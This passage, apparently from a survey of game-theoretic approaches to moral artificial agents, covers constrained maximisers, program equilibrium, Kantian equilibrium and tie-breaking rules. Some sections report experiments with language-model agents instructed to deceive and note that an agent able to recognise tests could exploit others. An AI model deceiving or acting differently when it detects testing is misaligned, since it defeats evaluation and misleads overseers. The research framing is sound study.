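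Changing the payoffs does not help when the morally relevant fact lies in the past and the agent has no record of it. Suppose Ann betrays Bob in round 1. In round 2, Bob defects in reply and Ann cooperates to make amends. In round 3, the deontological rule lets Ann defect on Bob without penalty, because Bob has just defected. With a memory of one round, her reward is the same whether his defection was justified retaliation or an unprovoked attack. Promises, debts and apologies raise the same difficulty over longer periods. The designer could add more history to the state, but each remembered round multiplies the number of states by four. With ten rounds of memory, the Q-learners would face more than a million states, and in 10,000 rounds they would never see most of them.

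## Agents that cooperate only with cooperators

Most of the learners trained with moral rewards cooperated with everyone, and selfish learners exploited them. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier described an agent without this weakness. It has ordinary self-interested payoffs, but it restrains its pursuit of them when dealing with others who do the same. Gauthier wanted to show that self-interest alone gives people a reason to be moral. Programmers have since built agents that work in the same way, including some that read each other's code before acting.

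### Straightforward and constrained maximisers

A straightforward maximiser takes the action with the highest expected payoff at every choice, so it always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximiser does its part in a fair and efficient outcome if it expects the others to do theirs and if it gains more this way than if everyone maximised straightforwardly. Otherwise, it acts like a straightforward maximiser. In the soldiers' game, it stays if it believes its comrade is a constrained maximiser and flees if it doesn't. It also cooperates with such a partner in the last round of a repeated game, where a straightforward maximiser would defect.

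Fairness matters when there are several efficient outcomes. According to Koons (1994), Gauthier's standard was to divide the gains from cooperation so that the smallest relative benefit is as large as possible. Agents with different ideas of fairness may favour different outcomes and so fail to cooperate. In a symmetric Prisoner's Dilemma, however, mutual cooperation is the obvious candidate.

If all players can see each other's dispositions, two constrained maximisers get 3 each in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, and every other pairing ends in mutual defection, with 2 each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the choice of disposition as a game in its own right. In that game, being constrained never gives a player a lower payoff than the alternative and sometimes gives a higher one.

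*Straight Versus Constrained Maximization* (Sobel, 2020) examines how Gauthier set the argument for constrained maximising among such transparent agents against a rival argument for straightforward maximising. The rival argument takes the others' behaviour as given. A straightforward maximiser gets 4 from a cooperator and a constrained one only 3, so it seems better to be straightforward. Gauthier rejected this because transparent agents' behaviour towards you depends on what you are like, so a straightforward maximiser would never get the chance to collect the 4.

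### How well agents must recognise each other

Gauthier assumed that real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not perfectly. To find out when constraint is advantageous under this assumption, we can scale the payoffs so that exploiting someone yields 1 and being exploited yields 0. Mutual cooperation yields $c$ and mutual defection yields $d$, with $c$ larger than $d$. Let $r$ be the share of constrained maximisers in the population, $p$ the chance that two of them recognise each other, and $q$ the chance that a straightforward maximiser fools a constrained one.

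Everyone can count on $d$ as a starting point. A constrained maximiser meets another with probability $r$, and with probability $p$ they then cooperate and gain $c-d$. It meets a straightforward maximiser with probability $1-r$, and with probability $q$ it then loses $d$. Its expected payoff is therefore

$$d + rp(c-d) - (1-r)qd$$

A straightforward maximiser improves on $d$ only by fooling someone, which yields an extra $1-d$. Its expected payoff is

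$$d + rq(1-d)$$

Constraint pays when the first expression is larger than the second. Dividing through by $rq(c-d)$ gives Gauthier's condition:

$$\frac{p}{q} > \frac{1-d}{c-d} + \frac{(1-r)d}{r(c-d)}$$

On this scale, the standard payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. With $c = 2/3$ and $d = 1/3$, the right-hand side simplifies to $1 + 1/r$. Genuine recognition must therefore be more than 3 times as likely as being fooled if half the population is constrained, and more than 11 times as likely if a tenth is.

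Suppose that constrained maximisers recognise each other 90 per cent of the time and are fooled 20 per cent of the time, a ratio of 4.5. When half the population is constrained, they average 2.35 on the original scale, against 2.20 for straightforward maximisers. When only a tenth is constrained, they average 1.91 against 2.04. The break-even share is about 29 per cent, so a few constrained agents scattered among defectors do worse than the defectors, even with fairly good judgment, unless they mostly meet one another, a difficulty they share with *Homo moralis*.

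The condition also shows why the appearance of constraint is not enough. The first term on the right is always greater than 1, because exploiting yields more than cooperating. If defectors pass as constrained as often as constrained agents do, $p$ equals $q$ and constraint is never advantageous, however many constrained agents there are.

The derivation assumes that two constrained maximisers either both recognise each other or both defect. In practice, one might recognise the other without being recognised, and so be exploited by accident. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, extended the argument to cover this possibility but still found it defective. He argued that it may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. The formula takes $r$ as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition, $r$ depends on those choices. An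 agent gains nothing by becoming constrained when nobody else is, so universal defection is an equilibrium here too.

### Danielson's robots

The philosopher Danielson (1992), in *Artificial Morality*, turned such dispositions into computer programs and entered them in tournaments of the Prisoner's Dilemma and other games. His Prolog programs could identify each other's strategies before making a move. Besides unconditional cooperators and unconditional defectors, he built Gauthier's conditional cooperator and a new type, the reciprocal cooperator, which cooperates only with agents whose cooperation depends on its own. It defects against unconditional cooperators because they will cooperate anyway.

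*Artificial Morality and Artificial Law* (Philipps, 1994) illustrates the difference with two merchants. The conditional cooperator always sells at a fair price, while the reciprocal cooperator does so only if the buyer bargains. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, the four types earn the following payoffs against one another.

| Your type | Against unconditional cooperator | Against defector | Against conditional cooperator | Against reciprocal cooperator |
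|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Defector | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Conditional cooperator | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Reciprocal cooperator | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The reciprocal cooperator matches or beats the conditional cooperator in every column. Gauthier called the reciprocal cooperator a moral monster. Danielson replied that conditional cooperators help unconditional cooperators to thrive, which in turn benefits defectors. In a population of 60 per cent unconditional cooperators, 10 per cent defectors and 30 per cent conditional cooperators, the defectors average 3.2 and the conditional cooperators 2.9, so defection spreads. If reciprocal cooperators replace the conditional ones, they average 3.5, the defectors still average 3.2, and the unconditional cooperators fall to 2.2.

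Philipps compares this to a farmer who kills all the rabbits in his fields to starve the foxes. He thinks the comparison becomes intolerable when real people replace the rabbits, and concludes that Danielson's attempt to derive morality from rationality fails. The arithmetic supports Danielson's claim about what drives out defectors, but it gives no reason to think the harm to innocent victims is acceptable.

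The table's entry for two reciprocal cooperators also depends on an extra assumption, because their rule does not determine what they do when they meet. Each cooperates only if the other's cooperation depends on its own, and neither can safely go first because the other is ready to exploit it. They get 3 each if they follow a tie-breaking rule suggested by Philipps, which is to cooperate with anyone who has the same rule. He adds that an agent that is ready to exploit others can lose more through distrust and bargaining than it gains.

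Chicken is harder for moral agents than the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Philipps's example, a storm threatens a dike that protects two farmers. Either farmer can save the dike alone, but each would rather leave the work to the other, and if neither works, both are flooded. With payoffs of 4 for leaving the work to the other, 3 for sharing it, 2 for doing it alone and 1 for a flood, a conditional cooperator facing a stubborn idler refuses to work and gets 1, although working would have brought 2. The bully prospers by giving way to tough players and exploiting soft ones. Danielson reported that his moral robots did better than amoral ones in tournaments that included Chicken, but Philipps found that fewer kinds of conduct are both moral and rational in Chicken than in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

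The success of any robot also depends on which others enter. Philipps counts 4 ways of responding to a move, 16 ways of responding to those responses, and 65,536 at the next level, including some that specifically punish Danielson's robot. Orr, in a review of *Modeling Rationality, Morality and Evolution*, a later volume that Danielson edited, highlights an essay arguing that no type of agent is best regardless of the other agents present. Danielson (2002), in *Competition among cooperators*, likewise noted that many different reciprocal strategies can survive evolution. In a later encyclopedia article, also called *Artificial Morality*, he wrote that early researchers, including himself, had expected ethics to solve problems considered impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma.

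### Programs that read each other's code

Cooperation can be an equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma if the players choose programs instead of moves and each program can read the other's code before acting. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the idea in 2004. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player could gain by submitting a different one. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of CliqueBot, a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. A player facing CliqueBot gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot and at most 2 by submitting anything else, because CliqueBot then defects. Two CliqueBots are therefore in equilibrium, and both cooperate.

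This works only if the two texts match exactly. If one programmer names a variable "opponent" and another names it "other", their programs behave identically but defect on each other, and both get 2. The same happens when one side fixes a spelling mistake in a comment. A CliqueBot also defects on every other kind of cooperator.

DupocBot, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", examines behaviour instead of wording. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. DupocBot is close to Gauthier's conditional cooperator because it also cooperates with unconditional cooperators. PrudentBot resembles Danielson's reciprocal cooperator because it also looks for a proof that its opponent would defect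 on a defector, a test that an unconditional cooperator fails.

It is less obvious what DupocBot does against a copy of itself, since each seems to need a proof about the other that already assumes the result. Andrew Critch and others showed that the copies cooperate, using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955:

1. Let $S$ be the statement that DupocBot cooperates with its copy. If there is a short enough proof of $S$, both copies find it and cooperate, so $S$ is true.
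2. The proof system can prove step 1 itself, because it can reason about how the program works.
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
4. A proof of $S$ therefore exists, and if the maximum length is large enough, both copies find it.

Small differences between programs designed to cooperate can still affect whether they cooperate with each other. CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Duclaux and colleagues proved that DupocBot defects against CupodBot while CupodBot cooperates. Their proof uses the fact that swapping cooperation and defection throughout either program's code produces the other. This symmetry means that the two programs must make opposite moves, and DupocBot must be the one that defects because no opponent can exploit it.

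Duclaux and colleagues also worked out the results for every pairing of eight programs, though some results depend on an assumption about how long certain proofs must be. The equilibria involve full cooperation, partial cooperation or full defection. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players choose DupocBot at least one time in nine. They then simulated populations in which successful programs become more common, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation. When they varied the set of programs and the assumption about proofs, at least 95 per cent of runs ended in full cooperation. This is more encouraging than Gauthier's formula, but these programs can identify their opponents exactly.

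They therefore repeated the experiment with partial information, which let each program narrow down which opponent it faced but not identify it with certainty. Each program cooperated if it thought it likely enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When the required probability was 80 per cent and the information described how opponents behave, removing 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity left every program defecting, while removing 48 per cent led to full cooperation. When the required probability was 50 per cent, removing 14 per cent of the uncertainty was enough, but programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. As in Gauthier's argument, cooperation depended on recognition reaching a threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other side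 sees, the possible equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game.

Proof search is far too slow for ordinary software. Duclaux and colleagues got their results by proving theorems about the programs, without running the searches. Programs can simulate each other instead of searching for proofs, but if each simulates the other simulating it, neither finishes. One solution is for each program to cooperate outright with a small probability and otherwise simulate the opponent and copy its move. With a probability of 5 per cent, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 steps on average. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which the entrants could read each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played at random.

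### Language models as readers and authors

Language models offer a faster but less certain way to read code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using them as approximate interpreters, so that an agent can respond to what its opponent's code means without relying on the code's wording or a formal proof. This would remove CliqueBot's weakness if the models understood the code well enough.

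Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this with 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Language models had to predict from a strategy's code whether it would cooperate in every one of ten rounds against a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when comments and descriptive class names were removed, and 84 per cent when every name was a meaningless string.

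Such accuracy may be enough for Gauthier's purposes. Suppose agents misjudge both cooperators and defectors 12 per cent of the time. Two constrained agents would then both judge each other correctly about 77 per cent of the time, and the ratio $p/q$ would be about 6.5. With the standard payoffs, constrained agents would do better than defectors once they made up about 18 per cent of the population. But nobody had written the test programs to deceive a reader, as a defector would have reason to do.

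In a further experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for two players and revise them over ten rounds. In each round, the programs played ten turns of either the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which players gather coins on a grid and harm each other by taking coins of the other's colour. Some agents were told to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceit or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, and the cooperative ones lost only moderately to the others. In simulated evolution, the agents told only to maximise their payoff took over in the Coin Game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive type could become established in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

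These results are weaker evidence about the effects of reading code than they seem, because repeated play may have sustained much of the cooperation. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first round of revision and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play.

Glass designed a game without code or repeated rounds. Each strategy is a short document in plain English, and one player decides whether to share a sum equally with another or take it all. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and works out which choice the deciding player's strategy implies. Sharing lowers the giver's utility by 0.68 and raises the receiver's by 3.43, so a player comes out ahead by sharing with up to five others if this gains one more partner who shares in return.

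Mirror, which shares with exactly those strategies that would share with it, was the most successful of nine strategies. It scored 59.1, against 48.1 for a strategy that always shares and 40.4 for one that never does. Two other language models each agreed with Claude, the judge, on at least 78 of the 81 decisions. When two strategies like Mirror meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking are both consistent with their rules. Claude chose sharing, so some of Mirror's success comes from that choice.

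The dispute between Gauthier and Danielson reappears in Glass's results. A strategy called Cooperation coalition, which came a close second, takes from defectors and from anyone who subsidises them, including unconditional sharers. Chivalry, in third place, treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes from the coalition. When Glass simulated strong selection from random starting populations, about 80 per cent of them ended with the coalition established and unconditional sharers nearly extinct. The other 20 per cent ended with Chivalry established and protecting the surviving unconditional sharers. Exploiters can therefore be deterred without driving out unconditional sharers, but protecting the sharers required Chivalry to be fairly common from the start. The result comes from a small, hand-picked set of strategies, and no player can promise one thing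 and do another, because the judge applies each document as written.

### Is it rational to act on the disposition?

In people, dispositions are less closely tied to actions. According to MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier first claims that it is rational to acquire the constrained disposition, and then that it is rational to act on it. Many philosophers accept the first claim but reject the second. Suppose your partner has already cooperated because she rightly judged you to be constrained. You can now get 4 by defecting or 3 by cooperating, and neither choice can change her move, so it seems rational to defect.

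Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which Orr retells from Gauthier's essay in the later volume, isolates the problem. A wealthy woman who is an excellent judge of intentions will pay you a million dollars at midnight if she believes you then intend to drink a toxin at eight the next morning. The toxin would make you violently ill for a day. You need only form the intention, since the money will already be in your account or not by eight. But you know in advance that when eight comes you will have no reason to drink. Kavka and Michael Bratman concluded that a rational person therefore cannot form the intention, while Gauthier thought a rational person could.

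Gauthier replies that we should judge actions by the way of deliberating that produces them. People who carry out their worthwhile plans get the million and a day of illness, and people who reconsider at eight get neither. If practical reason is supposed to make our lives go better, he sees no sense in calling the second group more rational. Edward McClennen's principle of resolute choice is similar. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will want later and rules out any plan she would then abandon. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that is best as a whole and treats it as settling her later choices, unless something unforeseen happens. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two resolute players who can recognise each other get 3 each, while two sophisticated players get 2 each.

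Critics answer that a useful disposition can produce irrational acts. In an example from Derek Parfit, a man threatened by a robber takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is not. Similarly, a disposition to retaliate even when doing so would be ruinous may be worth having if it deters attack, but if the attack comes anyway, retaliating only adds to the damage. Gauthier later distinguished cooperation from retaliation by asking whether carrying out the plan leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. Returning cooperation passes this test, since a payoff of 3 is better than 2, but carrying out a failed threat does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such replies have not satisfied the critics, and this approach has been less influential than those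 that appeal to guilt or social sanctions.

A designer of artificial agents can avoid part of the dispute. She chooses a program rather than a single act, so it is enough that having the conditional program is advantageous. Glass similarly argues that, in his game, a strategy that took where Mirror shares would be a different document, and others would treat it differently. But this holds only if the code or document that others read determines what the agent does. An agent that can revise its plans after inspection is in the same position as the person with the toxin at eight in the morning. An agent that can tell when it is being tested has a simpler way to exploit others. Duclaux and colleagues point out that testing deters exploitation only if the agent cannot distinguish the tests from the real interaction.

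## Moral solution concepts: changing what counts as solving the game

A designer can change the solution concept without changing the agent's payoffs. The agent then looks for an outcome that meets a moral standard rather than for a Nash equilibrium. Some of these standards depend on what the players have already done for each other, which a payoff attached to the final outcome cannot reflect.

### Betrayal in the trust game

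In the trust game, an economic experiment, one player receives $100 and may send any part of it to another. The experimenter triples whatever she sends, and the receiver may return any part of the tripled amount. *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence* (Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which she sends $50, he receives $150 and returns $75, and she finishes with $125 and he with $75.

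If both players care only about their own money, the receiver returns nothing. The sender foresees this and sends nothing, so the sender finishes with $100 and the receiver with $0. Solving a game this way, from the last choice back to the first, is called backward induction. In experiments, however, people generally send money and return some of it. Conitzer and colleagues doubt that poor reasoning is the main explanation, because the game is so simple. They think many people feel it is wrong to keep everything after someone has trusted them.

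Adding altruism to the final payoffs does not capture betrayal of trust. Suppose the receiver has $150, the sender has $50, and the receiver is deciding whether to give her $75. In one case, she gave up $50 to put them in this position. In another, the experimenter handed out the two sums and she risked nothing. The possible final amounts are the same in both cases, so a utility that depends only on those amounts must lead to the same choice. Yet keeping the money betrays her only in the first case. What he owes her depends on what she could have had without trusting him, and finding that out requires solving the game. Conitzer and colleagues therefore argue that the moral assessment has to be part of solving the game and cannot come before it.

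### Solving the game more than once

Letchford, Conitzer and Jain (2008), in *An "ethical" game-theoretic solution concept for two-player perfect-information games*, turned this idea into a procedure. As Conitzer and colleagues describe it, it first solves the game for selfish players. It then changes their preferences so that each player wants the other to get at least as much as in the last solution, unless that would leave the first player with less than he or she got in it. It solves the game again with the new preferences, and repeats.

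The steps are easiest to follow in a simplified trust game, where the sender can send $0, $50 or $100 and the receiver can return only multiples of $100.

1. With selfish players, the receiver would return nothing, so the sender sends nothing. They get $100 and $0.
2. The receiver now wants the sender to have at least $100. If she sends $50, he returns $100, and they finish with $150 and $50. If she sends $100, he returns $100 of his $300, and they finish with $100 and $200. She does best by sending $50.
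3. The receiver now wants her to have at least $150, provided he keeps at least $50. If she sends $100, he can satisfy both conditions by returning $200. She therefore sends everything, and they finish with $200 and $100.
4. Solving the game again changes nothing.

Both players end up $100 better off than under selfish play, but this even split depends on the sums available. If the receiver can return any amount, he meets the condition in step 2 by bringing the sender back to exactly $100, however much she sent. She is then safe from betrayal but gains nothing by trusting him. The $75 in the original example is more than this standard requires, so the concept rules out betrayal but does not determine what return would be fair.

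In a lecture on the same work, Conitzer and colleagues gave a parking game as another example. A driver waiting for a space is blocking another driver. If she keeps waiting, she gets 3 and he gets 0. If she moves aside, he can drive past, which gives her 4 and him 1, or steal the space, which gives her 0 and him 3. A selfish driver would steal it, so she stays where she is. If his preferences are changed in one particular way, so that he wants her to get at least 3, he drives past. She can then safely move aside, and both gain.

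Letchford and colleagues defined their concept only for two-player games with perfect information, where each player sees everything that has happened so far, as in chess but not in poker. It therefore applies to the sequential Prisoner's Dilemma, where it gives both players 3, but not to the usual version, in which they choose at the same time. The solution also depends on both players accepting it. A sender who entrusts $100 to a selfish receiver loses all of it, so she needs evidence of his character, just as a constrained maximiser does.

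### The action you would want everyone to take

The economist John Roemer proposed a concept that does cover simultaneous choices. In a Kantian equilibrium, as Roemer (2017), in *A theory of cooperation with an application to market socialism*, defines it for symmetric games, each player takes the action that he or she would want everyone to take. If $V(x, x, \dots, x)$ is a player's payoff when everyone plays $x$, the Kantian action is

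$$x^* = \arg\max_x V(x, x, \dots, x)$$

In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, a Kantian player compares the payoff of 3 from mutual cooperation with the payoff of 2 from mutual defection and cooperates. *Homo moralis* with $\kappa = 1$ does the same, but Roemer keeps the players' preferences selfish and changes only how they choose.

If players can randomise, the Kantian solution is not always full cooperation. Suppose that exploiting a cooperator yields 6 instead of 4 and the other payoffs stay the same. When both players cooperate with probability $p$, each expects

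$$3p^2 + (1+6)\,p(1-p) + 2(1-p)^2 = 2 + 3p - 2p^2$$

This is highest at $p = 3/4$, where it equals 3.125. Both players prefer this to a guaranteed 3, because one-sided defection now gives them a larger total than mutual cooperation.

Roemer proves that the Kantian equilibrium is Pareto efficient among the outcomes the game allows, whenever the game is symmetric and each player always gains when others contribute more. If some other set of contributions made somebody better off and nobody worse off, we could raise everyone's contribution to match the largest one. The player who made that largest contribution would then do better than in the Kantian equilibrium, with everyone contributing the same amount. This is impossible, because the Kantian amount is the best one for everyone to contribute. A similar argument, starting from the player who does least, covers overfishing and other cases in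 which each player's activity harms the rest.

Roemer accepts the Nash equilibrium, rather than the Kantian one, as the rational solution for strangers who meet once and have no grounds for trust. He also describes conditional Kantians, who recycle, for example, only if a large enough share of their community does. Even a few selfish players can then make cooperation unravel, as when some workers cross a picket line and others follow.

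Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre (2019) report some evidence that people reason differently when another person is involved. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, 28 per cent of participants cooperated. In a task with the same payoffs but no other player, nobody chose the equivalent of cooperation. This fits Roemer's account, but it would also fit altruism or a sense of fairness.

### When "the same action" has no clear meaning

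Kantian equilibrium depends on defining when two players are doing the same thing. Salonia (2025), in *A Foundation for Universalisation in Games*, shows that relabelling one player's actions can change the prediction. For example, two robots approach each other in a corridor that runs from east to west. If their actions are labelled "keep to your own left" and "keep to your own right", they pass safely by doing the same thing. If the same movements are labelled "take the north side" and "take the south side", doing the same thing makes them collide.

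Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre argue that Roemer's simple concept works well for contributing to a public good or restraining a harmful activity, but not when efficient cooperation requires people to do different things.

Differences between the players cause problems even when everyone has the same kind of choice. *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026) considers two people with incomes of 1 and 3 who can contribute to a public good. Each person's payoff is the total contribution multiplied by that person's remaining income. At the Nash equilibrium, the poorer person contributes nothing and the richer person contributes 1.5.

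If each person asks what amount both should give, the poorer wants both to give 0.5 and the richer wants both to give 1.5, which is more than the poorer person has. If they instead ask what share of income both should give, each chooses one half. But this leaves the poorer person worse off than if neither had reasoned morally.

| What the players do | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Poorer's payoff | Richer's payoff |
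|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Give the same share of income | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| Make the same gain over the equilibrium | 0.1875 | 1.8125 | 1.625 | 2.375 |

Roemer also recommends the second row when he extends his account to unequal players. Each player asks whether he would like everyone to scale their contribution up or down by the same percentage, and the solution is a point at which nobody would. In a fishing community, this prevents overfishing even when the fishers differ in skill. For hunters who share their catch equally, Roemer uses a different question. A hunter who wants a two-hour nap asks how he would like it if everyone took one. Roemer doesn't think people naturally reason in these more complicated ways, and offers them as recommendations.

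Grillo's own proposal, in the last row, counts two contributions as alike if together they give both people the same gain over the Nash equilibrium. This guarantees that nobody loses by cooperating, but it requires comparing one person's gains with another's. It also treats the Nash equilibrium as a fair starting point, and a richer person might object to this if their neighbour contributes nothing at that equilibrium. Salonia would instead have players universalise equal sacrifices, which makes the prediction independent of labels. Grillo replies that each player works out these sacrifices separately, so their combined actions may be neither efficient nor good for everyone.

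Grillo also proves that any efficient outcome that leaves everyone better off than the Nash equilibrium can result from Kantian reasoning, given a suitable definition of "alike". So the instruction to do what you would want everyone to do cannot by itself determine how to share the gains. The players have to agree on that when they choose the definition.

### Hard computations and failed coordination

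In *Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents*, Istrate (2020) found that Kantian strategies can be hard to compute even in symmetric games. Without randomising, an agent can find the Kantian action by comparing what each action would yield if everyone took it. But finding the best random strategy for everyone to share is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known.

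The proof turns a question about networks into a game. Two players each name a member of a social network. Both get 1 if they name two different people who know each other, and 0 otherwise. The players do best by choosing at random from the largest group whose members all know one another. If that group has $k$ members, the players name different people with probability $1 - 1/k$, so the size of the group can be calculated from their expected payoff. Finding the largest such group is an NP-hard problem. The result concerns the worst cases among large games, so it is not an obstacle in games with two or three actions.

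Agents can also fail when several actions are equally good. In one of Istrate's games, two players get 5 each if both choose C or both choose E. If one chooses C and the other E, they get 1 and 2, the worst payoffs in the game. Two Kantian players who toss coins to decide between C and E expect only 3.25 each. They would get 4 each if both chose a third action, D, but no Kantian would choose it. Istrate defines the price of miscoordination as the ratio of the best payoff to the payoff from such random choices. In some games with $k$ players and $r$ equally good actions, it can be as high as $r^{k-1}$. For example, if five friends each pick one of three equally good meeting places at random, without talking, they all pick the same one in only 1 of 81 tries on average.

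Sometimes the players need to act differently from one another. In the Platonia Dilemma, which Istrate takes from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, 20 people may each submit their name for a prize, but a person wins only by being the only one to submit. If everyone submits with the same probability, the best choice is 1/20, which gives each person a 1.9 per cent chance of winning. They would do better with a common procedure in which each person picks a random number from 0 to 19 and announces it, and the remainder when the total is divided by 20 determines who submits. Each person then has a 5 per cent chance, and somebody always wins.

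Here everyone follows the same rule, although only one of them submits a name. Istrate builds a more general Kantian equilibrium on this idea, using a version of program equilibrium in which all players run the same program. It inherits program equilibrium's problem of deciding when two programs are the same, and covers only games that are symmetric or nearly so. Istrate doubts that a fully general version would be useful in practice.

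Instead, Istrate proposes five narrower concepts, each of which a computer can solve quickly by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. They can be compared in a game where two players get 10 and 1 if both choose C, 4 and 2 if both choose D, and nothing if they choose differently.

| Concept | What it aims for | Solution | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawlsian | Highest payoff for the worst-off player | Both choose D | 4, 2 |
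| Bentham–Harsányi | Highest total | Both choose C | 10, 1 |
| Best-off | Highest payoff for any one player | Both choose C | 10, 1 |
| Rawlsian percentile | Nobody far down their own ranking of the efficient outcomes | Toss a coin between C and D | 7, 1.5 |
| Aspiration | Lowest chance of disappointment for the player most likely to be disappointed | Toss a coin between C and D | 7, 1.5 |

Under the aspiration concept, players are disappointed if they get less than the median of their payoffs from the efficient outcomes. Like the percentile concept, it uses only each player's own payoffs, while the first three concepts compare one player's payoff with another's. Istrate points out that parents often make the kind of sacrifice for a child that the best-off concept involves, though the concept may look unfair. When everyone has the same interests and does best by acting alike, all five concepts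 agree with Kantian equilibrium. They give different results when interests differ, so a designer who replaces the Kantian concept with one that is faster to compute has to choose a standard of fairness.

Istrate also describes agents with limited greed, which abandon the Kantian action only if doing so would bring them more than $\lambda$ times the Kantian payoff. In the standard Prisoner's Dilemma, exploiting a cooperator brings 4 instead of 3, so an agent with $\lambda = 1.5$ cooperates and one with $\lambda = 1.2$ defects.

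### Kantian machines on shared roads

*Designed to Cooperate* (Loke, 2021) proposes "Kantian cooperative machines" for public places where vehicles and robots with different owners compete for space. Each machine would choose the action it would prefer all of them to take. Cars could help one another find parking spaces and choose routes that avoid jams. Delivery robots could go in single file where a pavement narrows, even if this slowed them down, and could warn others of hazards or help broken-down robots.

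Loke combines this Kantian question with the simpler rule of trying cooperation first and considering alternatives only if there are problems. The two can conflict. In a version of the Stag Hunt where a rabbit is worth more than a share of the stag, a machine that always tries cooperation first hunts the stag, while one that asks the Kantian question hunts the rabbit and does better. Loke expects most encounters on roads and pavements to resemble the ordinary Stag Hunt, in which both rules recommend cooperation. He acknowledges that a cooperative machine may lose out if another machine is faulty or malicious.

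The proposal is a commentary without experiments. Traffic also has many of the asymmetries that cause problems for Kantian equilibrium. When two robots reach a gap wide enough for one, it is bad for both if they both go or both wait. They need a common rule that assigns them different actions, such as letting the robot that arrived first go first. Loke suggests that a city could provide cooperation rules for robots to download, and could certify robots as cooperative after something like a driving test. Shared rules would also prevent the miscoordination in Istrate's examples, although the city would then be doing much of the moral reasoning.

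### Using others' welfare only to break ties

A more modest agent pursues its own payoff and considers other players only to break ties among its own best options. Megiddo (2023), in *On "Indifference" and Backward Induction in Games with Perfect Information*, shows how much these ties can matter with an example in which Ann decides whether Bob gets 1 or 0, and Bob then decides whether Ann gets 1 or 0. Bob's choice doesn't affect his own payoff, so self-interest gives him no reason to prefer either option, but Ann's whole payoff depends on what he chooses.

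If Bob always breaks the tie in Ann's favour, she gets 1 whatever she does and has no selfish reason to be generous to him. If he favours her only when she has favoured him, she does best by giving him 1, and both get 1. This rule is tit-for-tat applied to ties, and Bob loses nothing by following it.

*Self interest cumulative subtraction games* (Bhagat, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compares friendly and hostile ways of breaking ties. Two players take turns removing pebbles from a heap and keep what they take, and the rules allow only certain numbers of pebbles per turn. Suppose the heap has 14 pebbles and each player must take 3 or 5. If Alice starts by taking 5, Bob then takes 5 and Alice takes 3, which leaves one pebble that nobody can take. Alice ends with 8 and Bob with 5. If she starts by taking 3, the best play continues with Bob taking 3, Alice 5 and Bob 3. Alice still ends with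 8 but Bob gets 6, so a friendly Alice starts with 3 and a hostile one with 5.

Bhagat and colleagues proved that when the rules allow exactly two sizes of move, neither player ever does worse when both are friendly than when both are hostile. They also proved that a player never gains by switching from friendly to hostile play against a friendly opponent. With three sizes of move, switching occasionally helps the player, as it does when players may take 4, 5 or 9 pebbles. The researchers conjecture that mutual friendliness is still never worse than mutual hostility, and their computer searches support this. The results assume that players commit in advance to a way of breaking ties and can calculate perfectly.

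Breaking ties in others' favour is about the least a designer could ask of an ethical agent, and it doesn't prevent harm when the agent has even a small selfish reason to cause it. The standard Prisoner's Dilemma has no ties, so an agent that follows only this rule defects. The rule can still be useful as part of another solution concept. In the trust game where the receiver restores the sender to exactly $100, the sender has nothing to gain or lose by sending money. If she breaks that tie in the receiver's favour, she sends everything and he finishes with $200.

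### What a game tree leaves out

All these concepts take the description of the game as given. For games played in turns, the usual description is a tree, with a branch for each action and the players' payoffs at the ends. Conitzer and colleagues use a runaway train to show what such a tree can leave out. The train will kill one person unless a bystander diverts it to another track, where it will kill a different person. With a payoff of −100 for death and 0 otherwise, the payoffs to the bystander, the first person and the second person are 0, −100 and 0 if the bystander does nothing, and 0, 0 and −100 if the bystander diverts the train.

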